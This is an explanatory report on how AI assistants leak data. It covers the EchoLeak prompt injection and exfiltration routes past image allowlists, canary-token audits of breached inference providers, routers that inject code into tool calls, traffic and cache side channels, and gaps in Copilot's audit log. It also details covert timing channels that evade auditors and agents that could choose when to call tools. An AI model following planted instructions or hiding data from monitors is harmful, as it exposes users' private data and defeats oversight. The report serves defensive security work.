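Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says that the same pattern had already appeared in a dozen products. He attributes it to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the leak. An assistant that reads its user's email has the first two by design, although users can limit the damage by disconnecting accounts it doesn't need. Filters on incoming text are meant to remove the second, but Ravia argues that they are hard to train because planted instructions take so many forms and good examples of real attacks are scarce. The remaining option is to remove the assistant's way of sending data out.

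The most common approach is to restrict which addresses may load. A website sends the browser a list of approved image sources, and the browser refuses all others. This blocked the simplest form of EchoLeak, in which Aim's researchers pointed an image directly at an outside server. But Copilot's list had 29 different entries, 11 of which approved every site under a given domain, and one approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request. Bing did the same in SearchLeak and ReLeak. An operator therefore has to check what each listed service does with the addresses it receives, as well as who owns it.

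The same restriction can apply to programs. In an interview reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, Adversa's Rony Utevsky explained that the Grok attack doesn't work on Google's Gemini because Gemini's programs can't reach outside websites. Copilot was supposed to have the same protection. The two cases suggest that isolation works when someone enforces it, and that operators should test it instead of relying on the documentation.

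Removing remote images from answers is stricter, since no image can then leak anything, whichever site it comes from. The filter has to finish before the browser displays the answer. Operators sometimes have their own server fetch images for the user, which hides the user's location from the site but doesn't protect data in the image's address, because the server's request delivers that data just as the browser's would. With images removed, data can still leak through links that a user clicks, saved documents or programs.

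Showing users each link's full address would let them see where it goes and what data it carries. If the homeowner saw Firm A's name and "budget=4000", they might not click. But the assistant could write the budget in a code that looks like a harmless reference number, and many legitimate links contain long strings like this. Showing full addresses also wouldn't protect against images that load automatically, and SearchLeak's victims would have seen a real Microsoft address. Users may overlook a full address, just as many overlook advertising labels.

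A filter can check the addresses for the user by searching them for names, passwords or figures from the files the assistant has read. This is easy to run and catches data in plain form, but it misses data hidden with even a simple code. A safer rule is to allow only exact copies of addresses from trusted sources, which blocks every address the assistant composed itself. If the rule also accepted addresses from the attacker's email, the assistant could still leak information by choosing among them. A choice from *n* addresses carries up to log₂ *n* bits, so 128 addresses would be enough to reveal the 7 bits of the homeowner's budget.

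### Tracking which data may go where

These defences check the form in which data leaves, while data-flow tracking checks where it came from. Ravia calls EchoLeak a scope violation because an email from outside the company caused the model to use data from inside it without the employee's consent. He thinks developers need a specific name for this problem to build protection against it, just as programmers developed a specific defence against one common type of memory error once they had distinguished it from the rest.

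To track data, the system labels each source with the people who may receive it. Anything the assistant writes may depend on everything in its context, so only people allowed to receive all the sources may receive the output:

recipients(output) = recipients(source 1) ∩ recipients(source 2) ∩ …

where ∩ means that a person must be on both lists. Firm A may see its own quote, but only the homeowner may see the budget and Firm B's quote. Once the assistant has read all three, the homeowner is the only permitted recipient. The comparison may appear on the homeowner's screen, but the system blocks any image, document or program that would contact Firm A.

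Encoding the data doesn't help the attacker, because the system doesn't have to recognise the planted instructions or find the budget in the address. The system also works against steganography. It blocks a perfectly disguised email to Firm A as well as an obvious one, because both come from the same context. However, it has to check every route by which data can leave. A system that tracked data in Copilot's replies but not in the background processing of saved files would have missed the second ReLeak attack.

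The rule also blocks a lot of legitimate work. The homeowner may want the assistant to email Firm A and ask for a discount, but the rule forbids this because the assistant has seen the budget. One remedy is to have a model that has seen only Firm A's quote and the request for a discount write the email, while another model compares the quotes. This is harder when the email has to mention Firm B's price, as a good request for a discount might.

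None of these incidents tested such a system. Aim sells guardrails against scope violations, but Ravia's report gives no results for them, and Aim has an interest in presenting the problem as one its product can solve. Cato has a similar interest in its verdict on ReLeak, quoted by Faisal, that "too little progress has been made". Still, Cato's three working attacks a year after EchoLeak are good evidence for it.

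The other remedy is to ask the user for permission whenever the rule would block something, but people who get many requests may start approving them without reading them. Even a careful homeowner who read the full text of a polite email to Firm A would approve it if the budget was hidden in the choice of words.

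## Fake secrets that exposed breached model providers

An assistant can follow every rule about where data may go and still leak a conversation through its inference provider, the company that runs the model and has to read each prompt. An intruder at the provider can copy the boiler conversation without changing the reply.

An investigator can look for this kind of theft by planting a canary token, a unique fake secret, such as a password, that alerts its owner when anyone tries it. On 19 November, Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that his team at the industrial security company Dragos had put canary tokens in about two million prompts to AI services. The tokens exposed breaches at three providers, as well as companies that ignored customers' privacy settings.

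### How the secrets identify a leak

Security researchers also use canary tokens outside AI. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) describes leaving fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in files on decoy servers. Over six days, thieves stole 53 keys and tried to use each one within ten seconds of stealing it.

Dragos put similar bait in prompts between July and November 2026. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* and Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, describe a design with four steps:

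1. The team creates a unique secret, such as an AWS key, a password for a server, a web address or a reference to a private code repository.
2. It puts the secret in one prompt, sends the prompt to one provider, and records the model, router and privacy setting.
3. It watches every place where the secret could work. The AWS keys open real accounts that log everything, and the web addresses lead to the team's own servers.
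4. When someone uses a secret, the team looks up which prompt contained it.

The team used each secret only once because if a key sent to ten providers were stolen, they would know only that one of the ten had leaked it. A single use also helped them determine when the theft happened. The keys had to open real accounts, or Amazon would have rejected them and the team would have learned little about what the thief wanted. The accounts were empty, so the thief had nothing to steal and no employee's normal work could be mistaken for an intrusion.

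A prompt may pass through several companies, so knowing which prompt leaked doesn't always show who leaked it. Comparing secrets that took different routes narrows the possibilities.

| Secrets that someone uses | Most likely source of the leak |
|---|---|
| Those sent to one provider, through any router | The provider |
| Those sent through one router, to any provider | The router |
| Those sent to one developer's models, whichever company hosts them | The developer, if the hosts pass prompts on to it |
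| Those sent through one router to one provider, and no others | A company between them |

This works only if the auditor knows the route. Dragos therefore built what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard tool that lists the machines a message passes through on the internet. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own, and the nested messages revealed the chain. KBY Technologies reports that the team traced about 2,000 routes and that several hundred included a system the team could not identify.

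### Three breaches and some curious resellers

The earliest of the three breaches dates from mid-July. None of the providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The providers had handled real customers' requests alongside the bait. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too.

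In the largest breach, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. The attacker tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and passwords, and tried to add new users to keep access. This left tens of thousands of entries in Amazon's records.

A leak from Dragos's own records, which also held all the keys, would be unlikely to expose only the keys sent to one provider during a few short windows. Future auditors could check for such a leak more directly by creating some keys in the same way and never sending them. If someone used one of those, the leak would be in the auditor's own systems.

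Someone used fake secrets from two of the breached providers together, almost immediately, from a single rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both.

Other leaks required no break-in. Some marketplaces for AI services send each request to the reseller with the lowest price. Dragos found resellers who offered models cheaply, logged customers' requests and read them. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

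The same machine tested several AWS keys. One had gone through a router that secretly forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace, so prompts from customers who had never chosen the marketplace could also have been read there. The router's operator told Dragos that it had stopped doing this.

### Whether the answers gave any sign

Dragos found the thefts because people used the secrets, and none of the press accounts mentions anything odd in the answers. Some of the keys from the largest breach came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. These requests had no answer, so no test of the model's replies could have detected the theft. Comparing the service with a trusted copy wouldn't have helped either, because copying a prompt doesn't change which model answers it.

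Dragos concluded from the rejected requests that the attacker was copying traffic where it first reached the provider. KBY Technologies cautions that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, the attacker had each prompt before the provider could apply any retention setting.

The services' responses did contain some evidence about the route. The nested error messages revealed intermediaries, and The Hacker News mentions a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A customer who sent 200 tokens might notice a bill for 1,200, unless the seller also falsified the count. Neither clue shows that anyone kept or misused the prompt.

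### What zero data retention covers

Many customers try to protect their prompts by asking for zero data retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, explains that under this policy a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. The provider still has to read them, so the policy doesn't stop an intruder who copies requests as they arrive. In both smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests specified zero retention.

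Some companies also seemed to ignore the setting. Dragos reported that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Among requests that asked for no data collection or zero retention, the share was about two thirds. There is no sign that the setting helped, but the higher share doesn't show that asking for privacy attracted attention, since those requests may have used different models or routes. Prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models triggered the same visits, so those prompts must have reached the lab in some form.

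An opened link is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a stolen key, because a provider may have to open a link to answer a question about it, and a security program may open one to check for malware. Neither task requires trying a password on somebody else's server.

The timing of a visit can help distinguish these explanations. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the link from it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and inferred that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. However, the episode shows only that somebody had kept the link, not necessarily the rest of the prompt.

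### How the companies responded

The gateway OpenRouter acted three days after Dragos published its findings. On 22 November, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Some belonged to providers that Dragos had flagged, and others lost the status as a precaution. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use and checking whether providers forward requests to anyone else.

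Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named its three providers or said whether they are the same three. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that OpenRouter "apparently" removed AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. However, his source is a post on X, and OpenRouter had not confirmed any names by 1 December.

Several companies have published their own explanations. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, summarises those from Together AI, Phala and Novita, and the anoni.net article covers the notice from MiniMax, a Chinese developer.

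| Company | What it says happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent accidentally published an access token for a private collection of prompt samples. Someone downloaded the samples and searched them for credentials. | Mainly requests from four days between 24 June and 14 July |
| Phala | An intruder took over a server that lacked its full protection and could read requests during processing. | 21 October to 8 November |
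| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service by mistake. Third parties may have read or stored them. | No dates given |
| MiniMax | Its security system extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them and opened some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. | No dates given |

The intruders at Together AI downloaded samples that the company had stored, which a policy of storing nothing would have prevented. Together AI has since made zero retention the default for new accounts. At Phala, however, the intruder could read requests while the server was processing them, so a promise to delete them afterwards would not have helped.

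MiniMax does not deny opening the links, but it says that it recorded only web addresses and IP addresses, and that it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties. It has deleted the stored web addresses and switched the system off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. Dragos hasn't said whether MiniMax is the lab in its report. For that lab, Dragos reported opened links and attempts to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, and anyone who had kept only the addresses could have done both. The use of a password from the same prompts would have shown that more than the addresses had leaked.

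Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advises customers to assume that any secret they sent to three of those models is exposed. OpenRouter customers can restrict their requests to endpoints with zero-retention status. Switching off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. Dragos recommends buying directly from the company that runs the model, which leaves fewer companies able to read each prompt. Buying directly also has limits, since one large American provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after a single request.

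### Checking the program that reads the prompt

Some providers offer technical evidence that they keep their promises. They run models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine should not be able to read. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the program inside. A customer can compare the certificate with published source code before sending a prompt, and check whether that code stores anything.

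Phala sells this kind of protection, but Miller reports that its breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. He argues that the protection should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly.

Even with the protection switched on, a flaw in the approved program can let an intruder in. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate incident in which an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that runs the company's models. On 8 November, the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. The certificate can still be correct when this happens, because it identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe. Volunteer reviewers had noticed in August that some of SGLang's controls needed no password, but they missed the two other weaknesses the intruder used.

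### What silence is worth

An unused canary is much weaker evidence than a used one. The thieves in the largest breach used the keys from every request they took, so a single canary sent at the right time would have exposed them. A more careful thief might try only 1 in 1,000 stolen keys. By the formula for rare behaviour, 2,995 canaries would then have to be stolen for a 95% chance of at least one alert.

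If the thief also copies only 1 prompt in 10, the auditor has to send about 30,000 prompts. Dragos's two million prompts covered many services. Spread evenly over 2,000 routes, they would come to 1,000 per route. A thief on one of those routes who copied every prompt and tried 1 key in 1,000 would then have a 37% chance of triggering no alert. Three breaches is therefore a minimum, and the method is most likely to find thieves who copy many prompts and try many of the keys.

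More canaries don't help against a thief who never tries a key. Such a thief might sell the conversations, train a model on them or read them for business secrets. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a provider has been breached, and that half of all thieves would never use a planted key. If no canary ever triggers an alert, the chance of a breach is still

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

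Different bait can expose some of these thieves. The data broker who buys the homeowner's conversation has no use for an AWS key but might well sell an email address. The homeowner could create an address and use it only in this conversation. If a marketing email arrived there, the address must have leaked from the conversation. The homeowner would need to keep checking the inbox, since a broker may wait months before selling the address.

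Thieves can also learn from Dragos's report. As canaries become common, thieves may test fewer keys or avoid the kinds of secret researchers usually plant. This would make thefts harder to detect, but it would also protect customers somewhat, because a thief who can't tell a real key from a fake one takes a risk each time they use one.

### Routers that change the answer

A dishonest intermediary can also alter what it passes on, which leaves evidence in the output. In April 2026, researchers reported tests of 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* reports that one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen free routers used AWS canary keys that belonged to the researchers.

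Nine out of 428 is about 2%. At that rate, a random set of 20 services would contain no such router about 65% of the time, so it is not surprising that Wu, Zhao and colleagues found no confirmed injections in their 20. The rate for paid routers is very uncertain, because one case in 28 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

These alterations can be harder to find than the averages suggest. According to the news site Coin Insider, two of the routers acted only under certain conditions. A user might also approve a changed call without noticing. If the boiler assistant emails Firm B to accept its quote and a router replaces the address with Firm A's, the user will see the change only by checking the address.

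According to both press accounts, nothing in use cryptographically ties a provider's response to what the customer receives. If the provider signed each response, the customer's software could reject any version that a router had changed. Routers that convert responses between formats would have to pass on the signed original as well. Routers could still read and keep everything in the response.

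## What packet sizes and response times reveal

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that an eavesdropper who sees only encrypted traffic can often tell which topic a user has raised, without needing to break into the AI provider or run a router. The eavesdropper could be an internet service provider, a government agency or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. They only listen and don't change the assistant or its text, so the user has nothing to notice.

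### How encrypted traffic gives away a topic

Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. The ciphers that most websites now use combine each byte of a message with one byte of random-looking data, so

size of encrypted message = size of original message + *C*,

where *C* is a small constant. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's summary of the research, contrasts these with block ciphers, which round every message up to a multiple of, for example, 16 bytes.

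Most assistants stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready, so an eavesdropper sees a sequence of packet sizes and delays instead of only the reply's total length. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that DeepSeek's chatbot added a fixed 102 bytes to each token, so a 107-byte packet held a token of five characters. DeepSeek's developer interface put up to three tokens in a packet and added about 264 bytes for each, so an 804-byte packet held three tokens totaling 12 characters (804 − 3 × 264).

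The delays also depend on the text. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Predictable phrases then arrive in bursts and unusual ones more slowly. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study that used these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. At a low temperature, it succeeded more than 75% of the time with all four versions of speculative decoding. At a temperature of 1.0, its success rate ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

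To exploit these sequences, an eavesdropper first uses the service as an ordinary customer and records the traffic from questions on the target topic and from many other questions. They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier works because answers to similar questions tend to use similar words in a similar order, which produces similar sequences of packet sizes.

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. They wrote 100 phrasings of the question, sent each one 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They repeated this with 28 models. In each trial they kept 20 phrasings out of the training data, so the classifier had to recognise the topic in new wording.

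### One conversation in ten thousand

They scored each classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags. The curve shows precision at each level of recall. A perfect classifier has an area of 100%. Flagging at random would score about 50% here, because roughly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering.

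McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models exceeded 98%, but their table lists only 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. Packet sizes accounted for most of these high scores. On Mistral's large model, the best classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from delays alone. Google's Gemini models, at 82 to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models, at 71 to 78%, were among the least exposed. Gemini sends 18 to 56 tokens at a time, which hides a lot, but Nova Pro appears to send them one by one, so something else must protect it.

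In real traffic, a much smaller share of conversations would be about money laundering than in this test. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each target one. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, meaning that the classifier would identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those models, the projected precision was still 100% at 50% recall.

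The test was too small to establish this. For four of the 17 models, precision fell to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 other conversations would produce that figure, so each test probably contained about that many. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,340 conversations could still have an actual false-alarm rate of 0.13%, or 13 in 10,000. At that rate and 20% recall, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Microsoft calls the figures projections and notes that the amount and variety of the data limit them. The unrelated questions covered subjects such as rainbows and coding courses, so the results also don't show whether a classifier could tell money laundering from tax evasion.

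More data would help the eavesdropper. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, the researchers collected 121,111 conversations, and the classifiers were still improving as they trained on more of them. An eavesdropper could also combine several conversations from one person. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no indication that anyone has used the attack. That is weak reassurance, because a passive listener leaves no trace. An auditor can't detect such a listener but can measure how exposed a service is by recording their own traffic and training a classifier on it.

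### What padding and batching achieve

A provider can disguise the pattern by adding random text to each message, sending several tokens together, or mixing fake packets with the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defences on GPT-4o-mini, where they worked less well than on most models.

| Defence | Area under the curve, before | After | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
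| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested, and the researchers don't know why GPT-4o-mini was different. Fake packets also protected some other models better than they protected GPT-4o-mini. On Grok 3 mini, they lowered the score of a classifier that used only packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1%.

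Microsoft considers that its padding has removed the practical risk, even though the attack still scores 92.9% against it. A high score can leave little practical risk when the target topic is rare. Against four undefended models where the attack scored between 90% and 93.4%, its projected precision at 10% recall was at most 2.3%, or more than 40 false alarms for each correct flag. For two of those models, however, projected precision reached 100% at 5% recall, so an eavesdropper content to catch only a few people might do better.

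OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add random text of varying length to each message. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

Padding added by the model's provider may not protect the user. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of building an assistant and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. A business that builds its own chatbot on one of their models may receive the tokens in protected groups and then pass them to customers one at a time. The boiler assistant could easily work this way. In a test with ten medical topics, Zhang and colleagues identified the right topic in 73% of conversations over GPT-4o's developer interface and in 92% over a chatbot built on it.

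The researchers also tried to reconstruct entire conversations and report an average success rate of about 95%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because an attempt counted as a success if the result was at least 50% similar to the original. The medical prompts followed a fixed format, so the examples in the attacker's own collection passed 50% on five of the six similarity measures before any reconstruction. The results for legal documents are more informative. On DeepSeek's chatbot, the character-level similarity of the replies rose from 0.42 to 0.90, but on GPT-4o's developer interface it rose only to 0.49.

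Hiding packet sizes would still leave the delays visible. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent prompts in six categories, such as summarising, coding and logic puzzles, to ten open-weight models. Their classifiers identified the category of an unfamiliar prompt from the reply's traffic 67.37% of the time, and from timing alone 55.40% of the time. Guessing would be right 16.67% of the time. The abstract gives an overall figure of 76.7%, but the detailed results support 67.37%. Each category had only ten prompts, and the models ran on the researchers' own server, so accuracy on a busy commercial service could be quite different.

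Teams of AI agents leak information in the same way. Even after removing every feature related to size, Pouryousef and colleagues could tell in 54 to 59% of cases which of ten kinds of task a team was doing, because different tasks produce different patterns of requests and pauses.

### Caches that customers share

Response times can also reveal one customer's prompt to another customer who can't see the first one's traffic. Providers cache their calculations for recent prompts to save work. When a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, the model can skip that part, and the first token usually arrives sooner. If customers share a cache, one can send a guess and learn from a fast reply that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

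*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested whether commercial services shared prompt caches between customers. Fahey (2026) reports in *CacheProbe* that most providers have since separated the caches of different accounts or organisations, but that a router can undo this separation. OpenRouter normally forwards its customers' requests under its own account, so the provider treats them all as one customer.

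In November and December 2025, Fahey played both victim and attacker at three providers, with 250 pairs of measurements for each setup. Two accounts shared a cache at all three providers when they went through OpenRouter, but never when they contacted a provider directly. The usage reports that come with each reply showed sharing every time at Groq and for 4.8% of requests at OpenAI. Fireworks didn't report cache use, but there the first token arrived after 0.386 seconds on average instead of 0.428. The sharing stopped when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

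The victim's prompt was random text, and Fahey's simulated attacker already knew the first 95% of it. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can confirm a good guess, which is much easier than discovering the homeowner's budget from nothing. OpenRouter acknowledged the report but had not responded further when the paper appeared. *KeyPooling* (2026) examines the same weakness in other relays and relies mainly on the reported number of cached tokens, a count that network delays don't affect.

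Separate caches close this leak but lose the benefit of sharing. Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that separate caches increased the typical wait for a first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion weights at moderate load. Their alternative keeps the shared cache and slows replies only after someone has tried many different continuations of the same sensitive text. It delays the whole reply by a constant amount, because holding back only the first token would release the tokens queued behind it in a burst, which the attacker could recognise. In their tests, this defence reduced the success rate of three known attacks to roughly that of guessing.

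### Sending data through delays

All these leaks are by-products of making assistants respond quickly. An intruder who controls the server could also vary the delays on purpose. For example, the server could send a token at the normal time to signal 0 and 20 milliseconds late to signal 1, while an accomplice watches the homeowner's encrypted traffic. The words would be the same as those from an uncompromised server, so comparing them with a trusted copy's output wouldn't reveal the signal. Data-flow tracking wouldn't help either, because the reply goes only to the homeowner.

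Signaling through response times suits somebody who controls the server, because a doctored model's weights determine its words but not when the server sends them. A model that acts as an agent has more control over timing, since it may be able to choose when to make each tool call. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system for containing AI agents, lists the timing of tool calls among the channels the system cannot fully close.

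How much data gets through depends on how often ordinary variation in the delays misleads the accomplice. If they misread a fraction *e* of the signals, each delay can carry at most

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*) bits.

This capacity is 1 bit when there are no errors and zero when half the readings are wrong. If the normal delays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the accomplice misreads about 16% of the signals and each delay carries 0.37 bits. A 300-token reply then carries about 110 bits, enough for the homeowner's phone number and budget. If a busy network raises the standard deviation to 50 milliseconds, the accomplice misreads 42% of the signals and the whole reply carries about 5 bits, less than the 7 bits needed for the budget.

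Noise slows the channel but doesn't close it, because the server can use longer delays or spread a message over several replies. Similarly, *Covert Communications on Renewal Packet Channels* (2016) proves that a sender and recipient who share a secret codebook can still communicate in a simplified network with random queueing delays.

An auditor could probably spot a crude signal that adds 20 milliseconds to half of the delays. It raises their standard deviation from 10 to about 14 milliseconds, which a few hundred measurements would reveal if the server's normal behaviour were known and steady. *Attacking and Defending Covert Channels and Behavioral Models* (2011) confirms that signalling with two fixed delays visibly distorts the traffic. It also shows that a careful sender can keep the overall distribution of delays unchanged, so an auditor who checks only that distribution will find nothing.

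Nobody appears to have demonstrated such a channel with a language model or the server that runs one. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes the closest experiment, in which the owner of a web page works out which of four tasks a visiting AI agent is doing. Timing is one of six signals the page can use. But the page creates the signal, and the agent reveals its task just by doing it.

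To block deliberate signalling, an operator can put a gateway between the server and the user that releases one packet every 50 milliseconds, whether or not a new token is ready. If the model needs 30 milliseconds per token on average, a 300-token reply takes 15 seconds instead of 9, and the gateway has to send filler whenever the server falls behind. The packets must also be the same size. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) points out that padding does not change packet timing and fixed-rate sending does not change packet sizes. The gateway must be somewhere the intruder can't access, or the intruder could vary its timing too.

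Even then, the length of a reply can carry a little data. A choice among 32 possible lengths can encode up to 5 bits. *AgenticOS* likewise combines fixed time windows with fixed-size blocks, and predicts that this will shrink covert channels but not remove them.

Another defence, which Microsoft recommends to worried users, is to turn streaming off. This hides the sequence of delays without using extra bandwidth, but the user sees nothing until the reply is complete. The total response time can still reveal information. *Time Will Tell* (2024) shows that the time a model takes to translate a text can reveal the target language, because the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

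### Timing as a check on the provider

A customer can also use delays to check which model a provider is running, since models produce tokens at different speeds. Pouryousef and colleagues identified which of ten models had written a reply 66.5% of the time from timing alone and 95.7% of the time from all traffic features together. Two models built on the same base were still easy to tell apart. This suggests that a customer who had recorded the advertised model's normal timing might notice if the provider substituted another.

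Harmless changes also alter response timing. When Pouryousef and colleagues changed only the temperature, identification accuracy fell from 93.2% to between 75.0% and 88.8%, so a new setting could be mistaken for a new model. They also ran their models on one server under controlled conditions. Audits for swapped models usually sample the answers instead, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does with about a hundred one-token replies. No study appears to have measured how often a timing check would catch a swap.

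Timing might also reveal an extra processing step. If a router passes the boiler assistant's replies through a second model that rewrites them in Firm A's favour, the first words will reach the homeowner later. Suppose the wait for the first token normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds and the extra step adds 0.05 seconds. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the homeowner would need about 250 measurements before the change and 250 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the delay. A router that only copies the conversation can do so in the background without delaying the reply.

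Changes in load and routing can easily shift response times by more than 0.05 seconds. In Fahey's tests, uncached requests to the same small OpenAI model took an average of 0.57 seconds to return a first token in one setup and 1.77 seconds in another. At Groq, one set of cached requests took longer than uncached ones, 0.77 seconds against 0.46, although caching should make them faster. Taking more measurements would only give a more precise estimate of the busy server's response time.

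Alternating the requests being compared helps ensure that both sets run under similar conditions. Fahey did this with cached and uncached prompts, and counted a timing difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. A customer could similarly alternate between the suspect service and the developer's own. A lasting difference could still have an innocent explanation, such as different hardware or a longer network route.

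A dishonest provider can slow down a fast, cheap model to match the one it advertises, but it can't easily make a slow model faster. A service that answers much faster than the advertised model normally does is therefore more suspicious than one that answers slowly, although better hardware could also explain the speed. If the assistant's operator records when each step begins and ends, it can see which step took the extra time, which the customer can't.

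## What activity logs give defenders

The company that runs an assistant, called the operator, can record far more of the assistant's activity than users see. This record, known as an observability log, can include prompts, answers, tool calls, file accesses and timings. If someone discovers a leak months later, the log may be the only remaining evidence of what the assistant read and where it sent that information. However, operators choose what to record, and many leave out the text of the conversations.

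### What Microsoft records about Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot makes a good example because Microsoft documents its audit log in detail and outsiders have tested it. According to Microsoft's documentation, each exchange with Copilot automatically creates an audit entry if the customer has auditing switched on. An entry usually covers one prompt and its answer, and it holds:

- the user, the time, and the application they were using, such as Word or Teams
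- every file, email or other item that Copilot accessed, with its name, location and sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or changed it
- the plugins involved, which show whether Copilot searched the web
- the name, version and provider of the model
- warning flags for planted instructions in an item Copilot read, and for a user's attempt to get round its safeguards

The entry identifies the prompt and the answer only by number, and their text is stored elsewhere. This seems to contradict a separate Microsoft page, which states that the log captures prompts and responses. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) found the full answer in a compliance record in the user's mailbox, in an encoding that is easy to reverse. Purview, Microsoft's software for compliance staff, can also display the text.

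Microsoft keeps audit entries for 180 days by default, but the period depends on the customer's licence and settings. An administrator needs one of two audit roles to search them, according to the configuration guide *Control 1.7 — Troubleshooting*. Microsoft says compliance managers can read transcripts in Purview. *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes an interface through which other companies' security software can export conversations. The software needs a permission that Microsoft grants to applications, not to individual users.

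The list of items that Copilot read is better evidence than the warning flags, provided the list is complete, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. EchoLeak's planted email got past the classifier that was supposed to catch it. If the flags depend on the same classifier, the log entry for a successful attack would have no warning flag.

### File accesses that left no entry

For some time, the audit log's list of files was incomplete. In August 2025, the security training company Pistachio published *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, which reported that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without naming it in the log. A user could cause this deliberately with any file, but it also happened by accident. Zack Korman, who wrote the report, found the problem on 4 July while testing a product that relied on the log.

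By Korman's account, Microsoft released a full fix on 17 August and rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". It did not list the flaw in the public catalogue because, it said, the fix was automatic and customers did not need to act. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft did not inform customers.

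Microsoft's reason makes sense for future log entries but not for past ones. A company investigating an employee who left in the spring of 2025 needs to know that the log might omit files they opened through Copilot. Korman adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found and disclosed the same flaw a year earlier. If so, the gap lasted about twice as long as the default retention period, and many customers had lost their oldest affected entries before they could read about it.

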